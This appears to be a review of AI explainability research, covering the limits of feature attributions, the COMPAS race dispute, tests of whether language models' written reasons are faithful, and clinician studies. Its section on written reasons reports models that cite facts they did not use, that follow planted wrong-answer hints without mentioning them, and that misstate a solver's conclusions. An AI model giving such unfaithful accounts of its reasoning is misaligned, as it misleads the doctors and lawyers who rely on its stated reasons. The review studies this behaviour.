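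Chugh and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true weights as the number of variants grows, and that halving the error takes about four times as many variants. But the proof assumes that true weights exist, meaning that near the case the black box is a weighted sum plus some noise. The toy score does not meet this assumption because it includes an interaction. With enough variants, the range around LIME's 40 points for age would become very narrow, even though a different rule for weighting the variants would have given 35. A judge can therefore infer from a narrow range that another run would give a similar answer, but not that the answer describes the model.

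### What attributions cannot settle

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about another difficulty, which better sampling does not remove. The theorem applies to any feature attribution method with two properties.

- **Completeness** means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the baseline, which is the reference person or population.
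- **Linearity** means that if a model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. People often count them as advantages, because they ensure that the explanation accounts for the whole output.

The problem arises even when a model has only one input. Suppose two models predict a patient's risk from the dose of a drug. The baseline dose is zero, and the patient takes 3 milligrams.

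| Dose in milligrams | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 (the patient) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

In model A, each milligram adds one point of risk. In model B, risk rises by two points per milligram up to a dose of 2 milligrams, then falls by one point per milligram. In both models, predicted risk rises by 3 points between the baseline dose of 0 and the patient's dose of 3 milligrams. Because dose is the only input, completeness requires an attribution of 3 in both cases. A doctor who learns only that the dose contributed 3 points can't tell whether lowering it to 2 milligrams would reduce the predicted risk to 2, as in model A, or raise it to 4, as in model B.

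An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. In a third model, the risk might be 3 at a dose of zero, fall to 2 at 2 milligrams and then rise by one point per milligram, as in model A. The patient's risk would equal the baseline risk, so the dose would get an attribution of 0 even though changing it slightly would change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join had no effect on the survival result. The theorem means that the values alone could not support this conclusion, though it does not prove the conclusion wrong.

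The theorem itself concerns a person who has to decide between two possible local behaviours of a model, such as increasing and decreasing, using nothing but the attribution. Take any rule for making this decision. Its specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising the second, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Then

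specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, with ½ for each, as does always giving the same answer. No rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee more.

Two assumptions are necessary. First, the input must vary continuously around the case, and the baseline must include values outside the range that the question is about. Second, the set of possible models must include some that behave in a given way near the case and differently elsewhere, as model B does. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. A risk score with only a few yes-or-no inputs violates the first.

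Bilodeau and colleagues generalise the example in their proof. Whatever the model does near the case, they show how to change its behaviour further away so that its difference from the baseline produces any attribution they choose. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, because a model that could use hundreds of inputs may use only the dose, which then gets the same attribution as it would if it were the only input.

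Defenders of SHAP can reply that this is a worst case, because developers don't pick models to fool an explanation method and training might rarely produce one like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues answer partly with a second proof, which shows that for simple curves chosen at random, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also ran an experiment in which they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tables (wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and shellfish) and three of them collections of small images. For individual features, they asked whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was especially sensitive to the feature. To find the true answers, they varied the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded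 the network's output.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though in many cases they failed too. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test may be too harsh, since it used single pixels, whereas a radiologist looks at regions. None of the datasets came from a court or a hospital. Still, the results suggest that the theorem is relevant to models people would build.

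Several questions can be answered despite the theorem. If the model is linear, attributions describe its behaviour correctly. The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in the input, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the case, not on a distant baseline. For larger changes, the dependable method is to change the input and run the model again. A doctor choosing between models A and B needs one more run, at a dose of 2.

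When nobody knows which change to try, the number of runs needed can grow quickly with the number of inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models whose output can change by no more than the input does, and ask whether a change of up to 5% in an input can move the output by more than 1%. For one input, their formula gives a 1 − 0.6ⁿ chance of detecting such an effect with *n* random trials, which is 92% after five trials. For ten inputs that may act together, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials, which a developer with a fast model could run.

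### Does COMPAS depend on race?

The dispute over COMPAS and race also depends on what an approximation can reveal. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the calculation behind the claim that black defendants scored higher than similar white defendants. The reporters did not have the COMPAS formula, so they fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 people. It estimated the chance of a medium or high score from race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

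The regression gives an 18% chance of a medium or high score for a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no prior or later offences, and a 26% chance for a black man who is otherwise the same. The second figure is about 45% higher, which is the source of ProPublica's statement that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

Rudin objects that race may only be a proxy for age and criminal history here. Suppose COMPAS scores fall steadily between ages 25 and 45, and black defendants in this age band are younger on average. The regression does not distinguish ages within the band, so its coefficient for race would include the effect of this age difference.

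In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker give evidence that scores do fall in this way. They reason that a person with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula were linear in age, as its documentation indicates, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line, but in the Broward County data they lie on a curve. The raw score drops by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, 0.032 per year up to age 50, and 0.021 per year after that. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger.

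The 2018 preprint of this paper said that ProPublica assumed a linear relation with age, and Rudin's own article says the same. That is not quite right, because ProPublica used three age bands, which do not form a straight line. The version published in 2020 says instead that ProPublica "assumed a specific form for age". The bands may still be too coarse. On the reconstructed curve, the score falls by about 0.8 between ages 25 and 45, and ProPublica's regression captures none of that fall.

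Rudin, Wang and Coker then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with four kinds of model, with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562 for the linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 for a collection of decision trees. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

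However, a small gain in accuracy can hide a noticeable gap between groups. If two groups of equal size differed by 0.2 points on average, leaving out group membership would raise the error only from 0.562 to about 0.571, almost the change they found. On their curve, 0.2 points corresponds to between three and four years of age for a young defendant. Their result therefore does not rule out such a gap, though this rough calculation does not show that one exists.

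Their data also lacked many of the answers that COMPAS uses, including all 12 items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. The form includes a question about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, for example. If answers to such questions differ by race, a regression that omits them may attribute to race an effect that comes from the answers. The person's score would still be higher, but for a different reason, which would call for a different remedy. Rudin, Wang and Coker acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction.

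*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a separate reply to ProPublica, also concludes that its statistics were faulty and failed to show racial bias. In ProPublica's defense, the 45% figure describes who received higher scores, and the reporters did not need to know the formula to report that. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and the regression is easier to defend as a summary. The regression still depends on the age bands, so a finer adjustment for age might shrink the 45%. ProPublica's comparison of error rates does not depend on the regression, although Rudin, Wang and Coker object that a model using only age produces similarly unequal rates.

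They also cite an analysis by Fisher and colleagues that considered every model of a certain kind that approximates COMPAS well, and looked for those that depend on race the most and the least. This gives a range for how much COMPAS might depend on race. Finding where COMPAS lies in that range would require its formula and the missing questionnaire answers.

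## Do language models' written reasons show how they decided?

Language models explain their answers in prose. SHAP gives each fact about a patient a number, while a language model might write that the patient cannot join a drug trial because the trial requires stage IV cancer and the patient's cancer is stage III. A doctor can understand and dispute that explanation without knowing any statistics. But a model can write a good argument for an answer that it reached in some other way.

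Written reasons most clearly fail to show how a decision was made when one model decides and another writes. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a collection of decision trees predicts whether a patient has diabetes. A language model with access to medical reference texts makes its own prediction and writes reasons for it. The doctor sees those reasons whenever the two predictions match, which they did for 82% of test patients. The reasons may be medically sound, but the language model that wrote them did not make the decision trees' prediction.

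When a single language model both decides and writes, researchers have to run tests to find out whether its reasons are faithful.

### Testing a written reason

The tests look for two kinds of error, which *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) calls false attribution and omission. In a false attribution, the model cites a fact that made no difference to its answer. To detect one, a researcher removes or changes the cited fact and runs the model again to see whether the answer changes. In an omission, the stated reason leaves out a fact that influenced the answer. To detect one, a researcher adds something that should not matter, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the reason mentions the addition. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) tests models that read medical images in another way, by altering a model's written reasoning and checking whether its answer changes.

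In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) work through an exam question about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed vessel at the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol abuse. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone. It cited the facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder) and an underactive parathyroid gland.

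1. The researchers deleted the jaw and palate from the question. The answer stayed the same, so they counted the facial features as cited but unused.
2. They restored those details and deleted the heart defect. The answer changed, so they counted the heart defect as a real reason.
3. They repeated this for the other three. The mother's substance use made no difference, while the remaining two did.

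Three of the five cited items changed the answer when deleted, for a score of 0.6. It is less clear what deleting DiGeorge syndrome means, because it is the model's own conclusion rather than a finding in the baby.

The test can also miss facts that matter. Suppose anyone above 15 points on the toy risk score counts as high risk. The young person with many arrests scores 70, and would score 20 if older or 30 with fewer arrests. Changing either fact alone leaves the rating at high risk, so the test would count both as unused, even though changing both would make the person low risk.

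### Medical exam questions

Bolla and colleagues ran the test on six models and 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), which they take as a sign that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and generate justifications afterwards. The difference could also arise because low-confidence answers are more often wrong and may change whatever the researchers delete.

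Larger commercial models did no better. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three of them answer 100 exam questions in up to five steps, quoting the question exactly in each step. Blanking out one quoted passage at a time changed the answer in only about 10% of cases. They call this a lower bound on the influence of the stated steps, because this method misses the combined effect of steps that work together.

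Their test for omissions is harder to dismiss. They added a line to each question stating that a wrong option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The hint changed the answers, and two of the three models gave medical reasons without mentioning it. Hospital records rarely contain a hint like this, but a referral letter that suggests the wrong diagnosis might have a similar effect.

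### Articles and precedents

In legal work, the stated reason usually names a statute or precedent. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tests whether models' verdicts depend on the authority named. In its example, prison staff read a prisoner's medical letters without consent. The researchers ask a model whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether the same facts violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 but probably not of Article 3.

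On 30 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, six models named the right article in 80% to 100% of their answers, but swapping the article changed only 31.0% to 58.6% of their verdicts. Some of the unchanged verdicts were surely correct, since a case can violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the right answers differ. There were 12 such cases per model in a set of confidentiality agreements, where the models had to decide whether a contract imposed a given obligation. The verdict should have changed in all of them, but it changed in 50.0% to 66.7%. These figures still mix unfaithful reasoning with ordinary error, because a model that gives the same verdict twice in such a case must have got one wrong.

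In another test, they kept the question the same but replaced the name of a precedent in a US court opinion with "Doe v. Roe", then had each model choose which of five holdings belonged in the text. The choice changed in at most 21.7% of cases. The rest of the opinion may have been enough to identify the holding without the name. Either way, a lawyer who sees the right precedent in a model's answer cannot infer that the answer depended on it.

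### Do the reasons help anyone predict the model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests with misleading hints rely on a weakness that newer models are losing. If a model ignores the hint, the test reveals nothing about its reasons. They ask instead whether reading a model's reasons helps an observer predict its answer in a similar case. One language model assesses a patient for heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer about another patient who differs in one or two characteristics, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The measure is

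gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the accuracy of these predictions from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10/30, a third of the possible improvement.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes, the highest, and 6.0% for moral dilemmas, the lowest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle against taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar experiment that included human observers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

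Most of the gain, however, did not require inside knowledge of the model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This drop is evidence that a model's explanations contain a little information about the model that an outsider lacks. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, and Mayne and colleagues warn that a good average may not be enough where safety is critical.

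### VERDICT

Another option is to derive the decision from the reasons. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this with VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. The researchers first tested matchers that use a language model alone. They edited the records of rejected patients so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied, then ran each matcher again. The best one reversed 65.0% of its rejections and the worst 26.6%. One matcher judged eligibility correctly 87.9% of the time but reversed only 48.9% of its rejections.

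A clinician who checked a sample of the edits found about 80% of them valid. Even if every faulty edit was among the cases where the matcher didn't reverse its rejection, the best matcher would have reversed only about 81% of the rejections it should have. A matcher can still reject a patient after a valid edit because it left out another reason, or because the stated reason had no influence. In both cases, a patient could meet the stated condition and still be turned away. The matchers also handled missing information inconsistently. Even when the researchers applied an explicit policy to each missing item, the matchers reached the required decision only 71% to 81% of the time.

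VERDICT uses language models to read and write, but not to decide. Suppose a clinical trial requires stage IV cancer and kidney function above 60, and excludes anyone who has taken a certain drug. A patient has stage III cancer and kidney function of 75, and the record does not mention the drug.

1. A language model splits the trial's rules into separate conditions: stage IV, kidney function above 60, drug not taken.
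2. It looks up each value in the patient's record. For the drug it finds nothing, so it applies the hospital's policy, which here is to assume that the patient has not taken it, and labels this as an assumption.
3. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compares the conditions with the values. The cancer can't be at both stage III and stage IV, so the patient is ineligible.
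4. A second solver finds the fewest values that would have to change to reverse the decision. Here it is only the stage.
5. A language model writes up the result, including the assumption about the drug.

VERDICT, using GPT-4.1 as its language model, gave the reference answer for 90.2% of 552 patient-trial pairs, slightly more than the best matcher without a solver. A clinician preferred VERDICT's rationales in 13 of 16 comparisons with one matcher and 11 of 16 with another. The records were synthetic, and real ones are messier.

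Changing the conditions the solver identifies always reverses the decision, but this guarantee holds only for the translated case. If the language model misreads the record in step 2, the solver reasons correctly about the wrong facts. On a second set of 363 pairs, VERDICT disagreed with the reference answers 59 times. The researchers traced 10 of these to faulty translation and 31 to the handling of missing information.

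Contracts are harder to translate than trial criteria. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, had five language models turn clauses from real confidentiality agreements into logic. One clause required each party to return materials on request, and the translation added permissions and obligations that were not in it. The researchers also asked the models to state the solver's conclusion themselves, and compared their answers with a real solver's output. All five models sometimes presented a conclusion as the solver's when the solver had found too little information to reach one, at rates from 15.3% to 52.5%. The highest figure drops to 28.6% when translations that failed to run are excluded.

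People also find it hard to decide what a contract implies. Wang and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 81% of the examples, and most of their disagreements were about whether a clause contained enough information to support a conclusion. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question, and that a lawyer then accept or reject them.

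### Justifying a decision and explaining a model

Defenders of written reasons can reply that what caused the answer often doesn't matter. If a model's written reason for rejecting a patient is that the trial requires stage IV cancer and the patient doesn't have it, a doctor can check the trial's rules and the patient's record. If both confirm the reason, the patient does not qualify, however the model reached its answer.

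People's written reasons do not always show how they decided either. *Judge AI* (2026) compares GPT with 31 judges who had decided an appeal in an earlier experiment that varied how sympathetic the defendant was. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, but none mentioned it in their written reasons. Three judges reversed the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it. An appeal court can still check a judge's reasons against the evidence and the law without knowing how the judge actually decided.

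People can assess a model's reasons in the same way. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), law students graded models' reasoning in 30 human rights cases, focusing on its quality rather than the verdict. Such grading can justify a decision, but it can't explain the model, because that requires knowing what produced the decision. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about medical checklists, which verify what a model stated but not why.

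Justification works best when a single true fact settles the decision, as when a patient fails a mandatory criterion for entering a clinical trial. A single fact seldom settles a parole decision. A prisoner's file may contain both an old parole violation and several years of good conduct. A model could truthfully cite the first to support refusal or the second to support release, so confirming that the cited fact is true would not show that the decision was right.

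Even a fully justified decision is little evidence that the model will decide the next case correctly. Suppose a model rejects everyone over 75, and the patient with stage III cancer is 80. The rejection is correct, and so is the stated reason. The next 80-year-old has stage IV cancer and meets every criterion, but the model rejects this patient too and gives some other reason. A doctor who checks the second reason may catch the mistake, but could not have predicted it from the first. To find the pattern, the hospital would have to change patients' ages in the records and run the model again.

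Fairness between groups also needs direct testing. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) examines LegalBERT, a language model for legal text that sorts cases without writing reasons, so the researchers explained its outputs with SHAP scores for individual words. Using 11,000 human rights judgments, they trained it to predict which articles each case involved, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty left accuracy and the gaps between demographic groups almost unchanged, but made the explanations less faithful. When the researchers kept only the 5% of words that SHAP ranked highest, the predicted probability moved by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.13 for the original model. An auditor who looked only at the explanations would have noticed a change that did not reflect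 a change in fairness.

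## Do explanations help clinicians and judges catch a model's mistakes?

A doctor or judge who uses a model has to decide whether to follow each output. An explanation helps if it leads people to follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones. Researchers have tested this by giving people similar cases with and without explanations. The results are hard to compare because some studies measured whether people trusted the model, some whether people followed it, and some whether their decisions improved.

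### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is how far a model changes what a person does. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. For numerical estimates, they can measure reliance with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

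Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound scan that a pregnancy is at 200 days. The model's estimate is 220 days, and the sonographer settles on 213. The weight of advice is 13/20 = 0.65. It would be 0 if the sonographer had ignored the model and 1 if they had adopted its estimate.

Whether 0.65 is a good figure depends on whether the model's estimate or the sonographer's was closer to the true age. If the true age is 216 days, the model was wrong by 4 days and the sonographer by 16, so relying on the model was appropriate. If the true age is 204 days, the two errors are reversed and the sonographer over-relied on the model. A sonographer who ignores the model when its estimate is closer has under-relied on it.

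Relying more on a model can raise people's accuracy even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a model each decide whether 100 patients have pneumonia. Both are right for 60 patients, only the model for 20, only the doctor for 10, and neither for 10. The doctor alone is therefore right 70 times and the model 80 times. Their accuracy together depends on what the doctor does when they disagree.

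| What the doctor sees | Follows the model when only the model is right | Follows the model when only the doctor is right | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 10 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 75 |
| Prediction and a persuasive explanation | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 78 |
| Prediction and an explanation that exposes mistakes | 16 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation raises the doctor's accuracy by three points but also makes the doctor accept more of the model's mistakes. With a worse model, the same explanation would lower accuracy. The doctor does better than the model alone only in the last row. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the model alone beat both the person and the team, which is the pattern persuasion would produce. To find out whether explanations help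 people catch mistakes, researchers have to include cases where the model is wrong and report those results separately.

### Old age mistaken for pneumonia

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest such test on clinicians. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

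All the clinicians first assessed two patients without a model. They then assessed three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive the model's predictions with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray it had used, and 231 to receive the predictions alone.

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team trained a network to predict age from X-rays and presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model. Its heat maps highlighted bone, which tends to be less dense in old people, instead of the lungs.

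Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models hurt clinicians' performance much more than the standard model helped it, and the heat maps did not repair the harm. Clinicians who saw the biased models' heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference is not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heat maps may therefore have made things slightly worse or undone up to about two-thirds of the damage, and the best estimate is that they undid a fifth.

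This result counts against the robustness argument, because the conditions favoured the explanations. The maps highlighted the wrong part of the body, and the trained clinicians viewing them also had each patient's history and test results. But a clinician who saw a highlighted collarbone still had to work out that the model was using the bone, that bone density indicates age, and that the prediction was therefore weak evidence about the lungs. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

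Because the study was a survey, the clinicians could not examine the patients or order another test, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. They also saw only three cases from biased models. In a hospital, they might learn over several months that a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in old people, whether or not it provided heat maps.

### Adding the explanation last

In several smaller studies, clinicians see a case without help, then with a prediction, and then with a prediction and an explanation. This design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

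Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a foetus in three stages, from 65 ultrasound images at each stage. The average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 days with its predictions, and 14.3 days with its predictions and explanations. Only the improvement from adding predictions was statistically significant.

The network in this study worked by comparing parts of an image with parts of images from its training data, and participants saw those comparisons as pictures and heat maps. Because the explanations came from the model's own calculation and were not produced post hoc, a mismatch between explanation and model is a less likely reason for the weak result.

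Explanations made participants slightly more confident but did not significantly change their trust or reliance. With explanations, the weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of images for which participants relied on the model appropriately rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither change was significant. Even with explanations, participants under-relied on the model more than twice as often as they over-relied on it. The model's own average error was only 9.4 days, so they would have done better by always adopting its estimate. However, they do not normally judge age by eye, and might rely on a model less in a task they know well.

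Participants reacted to the explanations in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. After seeing explanations, one participant went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, and another dropped from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve, but age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would improve, so a hospital could not have used these characteristics to choose which staff should see explanations.

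The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes the second study, a 2024 experiment by Jin and colleagues. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was again not statistically significant. When the heat maps led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

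In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 cases and compared their choices with those of three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units when the clinicians worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the model's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. Neither reduction was significant by itself, but the total reduction was. Most of it came from the four less experienced clinicians. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 7.18 to 7.79 with the model's dose and to 8.49 with the explanation.

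Clinicians did slightly better with explanations in all three studies. The groups of 10, 35 and 8 clinicians were too small to rule out a modest benefit. But all three models were generally helpful, so explanations could improve the results just by leading clinicians to follow the model more often.

He and colleagues also tested faulty explanations. In ten cases, without telling the clinicians, they kept the model's dose but shuffled the reasons, so that facts about the patient appeared with the wrong effects on the dose. The benefit of the system shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for the less experienced group. A bad explanation evidently can make good advice less helpful. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the decline may mean that clinicians felt less sure, which is a reasonable reaction to nonsensical reasons.

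The way He and colleagues made their normal explanations is also a concern. They started with a method related to SHAP that also credits pairs of inputs, then added constraints to make its results fit medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a cut in insulin, and the original method found that this combination lowered the model's recommended dose. The researchers considered that medically wrong, and the constrained method showed the combination raising the dose. The dose came from the same model in both versions, so if the model really was treating the combination incorrectly, the constrained explanation would hide the mistake from the doctor.

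### Why most studies report benefits

Most published studies are more favourable to explanations than these. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models that read medical images. The table shows how many of those studies measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understand the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
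| Clinicians trust the model or feel confident | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnoses or other decisions improve | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinicians resist wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The review accepts comparisons with either unexplained AI or no AI at all, so its 23 positive results for decisions mix the effect of explanations with the effect of getting a prediction, and they may not contradict the studies above. One of the 23 is the neurosurgeon study, in which accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. The review counts this as a benefit even though 5.2 of the 6 points came with the predictions alone.

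Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight to be at low risk of bias. They describe the effect on clinicians' diagnoses for three of the eight, and explanations brought no significant improvement in any of them. One is the study of neurosurgeons. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as explanations grew more detailed. In the third, 45 emergency doctors saw predictions and heat maps for COVID-19 X-rays during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. A three-centre study of carotid arteries, which is not among the eight, did report better diagnoses in clinical use.

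*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. This is less favourable than 23 positive results out of 34, although these studies covered more than images. In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce accuracy when the model was wrong. Two others found that explanations of wrong advice made clinicians trust the model less, as defenders of explanations would hope.

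Favourable ratings are even weaker evidence. In one of the eight low-risk studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's outputs. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that people's opinions of a system did not predict how well they performed with it. Yet researchers most often collect opinions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on users' self-reports.

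Only six of the 51 imaging studies directly tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice. In one, clinicians followed the model in 86% of cases even when the researchers had chosen cases it got wrong. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an experiment that they left out of their main count because the researchers had drawn the explanations by hand. In it, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heat maps nor heat maps with numbers reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Another study tracked doctors' eyes and found that they looked at explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

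### Do examples work better than heat maps?

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations look more promising. These show the clinician a similar past case, or an altered image that would have changed the model's answer. They reason that a clinician can glance at a heat map and accept it, but has to compare an example with the patient. The comparison may prompt the clinician to consider another diagnosis.

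The strongest study on this question randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images, LIME explanations or another kind of heat map. People who saw counterfactuals reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and trusting a model more does not help when the model is wrong.

The two studies in which clinicians became better at resisting wrong advice had 16 and 10 participants. In the first, clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map over the image, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the second, clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single answer. Both studies changed how the model gave its advice as well as the kind of explanation, so a heat map for each of two competing diagnoses might have worked equally well.

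However, in a study with six clinicians, explanations that compared parts of an image with typical examples made people more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones. The review classifies this method as example-based but discusses the result under heat maps and other attributions, which makes the contrast between example-based explanations and attributions look clearer than it is. Nicolson and colleagues' explanations also used examples, and the improvement was not significant.

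A third approach explains a prediction in medical terms. In a study of foetal ultrasound at six hospitals, 46 clinicians mostly found explanations based on anatomical landmarks useful. For prostate scans, ten radiologists rated feature attributions poorly, while a separate study with seven found that explanations using clinical concepts improved scoring. The two prostate studies were small and differed in design. Clinicians may well prefer examples or medical concepts, but it is still unclear whether either would have kept people from being misled by Jabbour and colleagues' biased models.

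### Judges and counterfactuals

Experiments with real judges are much rarer. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight sitting judges from two US states that use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial points system with published weights. The judges read invented cases based on real ones, thought aloud and decided whether to release each defendant. They then saw counterfactual explanations, such as how the tool's recommendation would change if the defendant had missed one court date instead of two, and could revise their decisions.

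At first, the judges mistook the counterfactuals for new facts. One judge concluded that a defendant who had missed two court dates had missed only one. Others were confused because one list of changes made the recommendation stricter and another made it more lenient, and the two lists could not both be true of the same person. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges stopped considering them and kept their original decisions. The researchers gave the second group of four judges a live lesson on how to use counterfactuals, but the outcome was the same.

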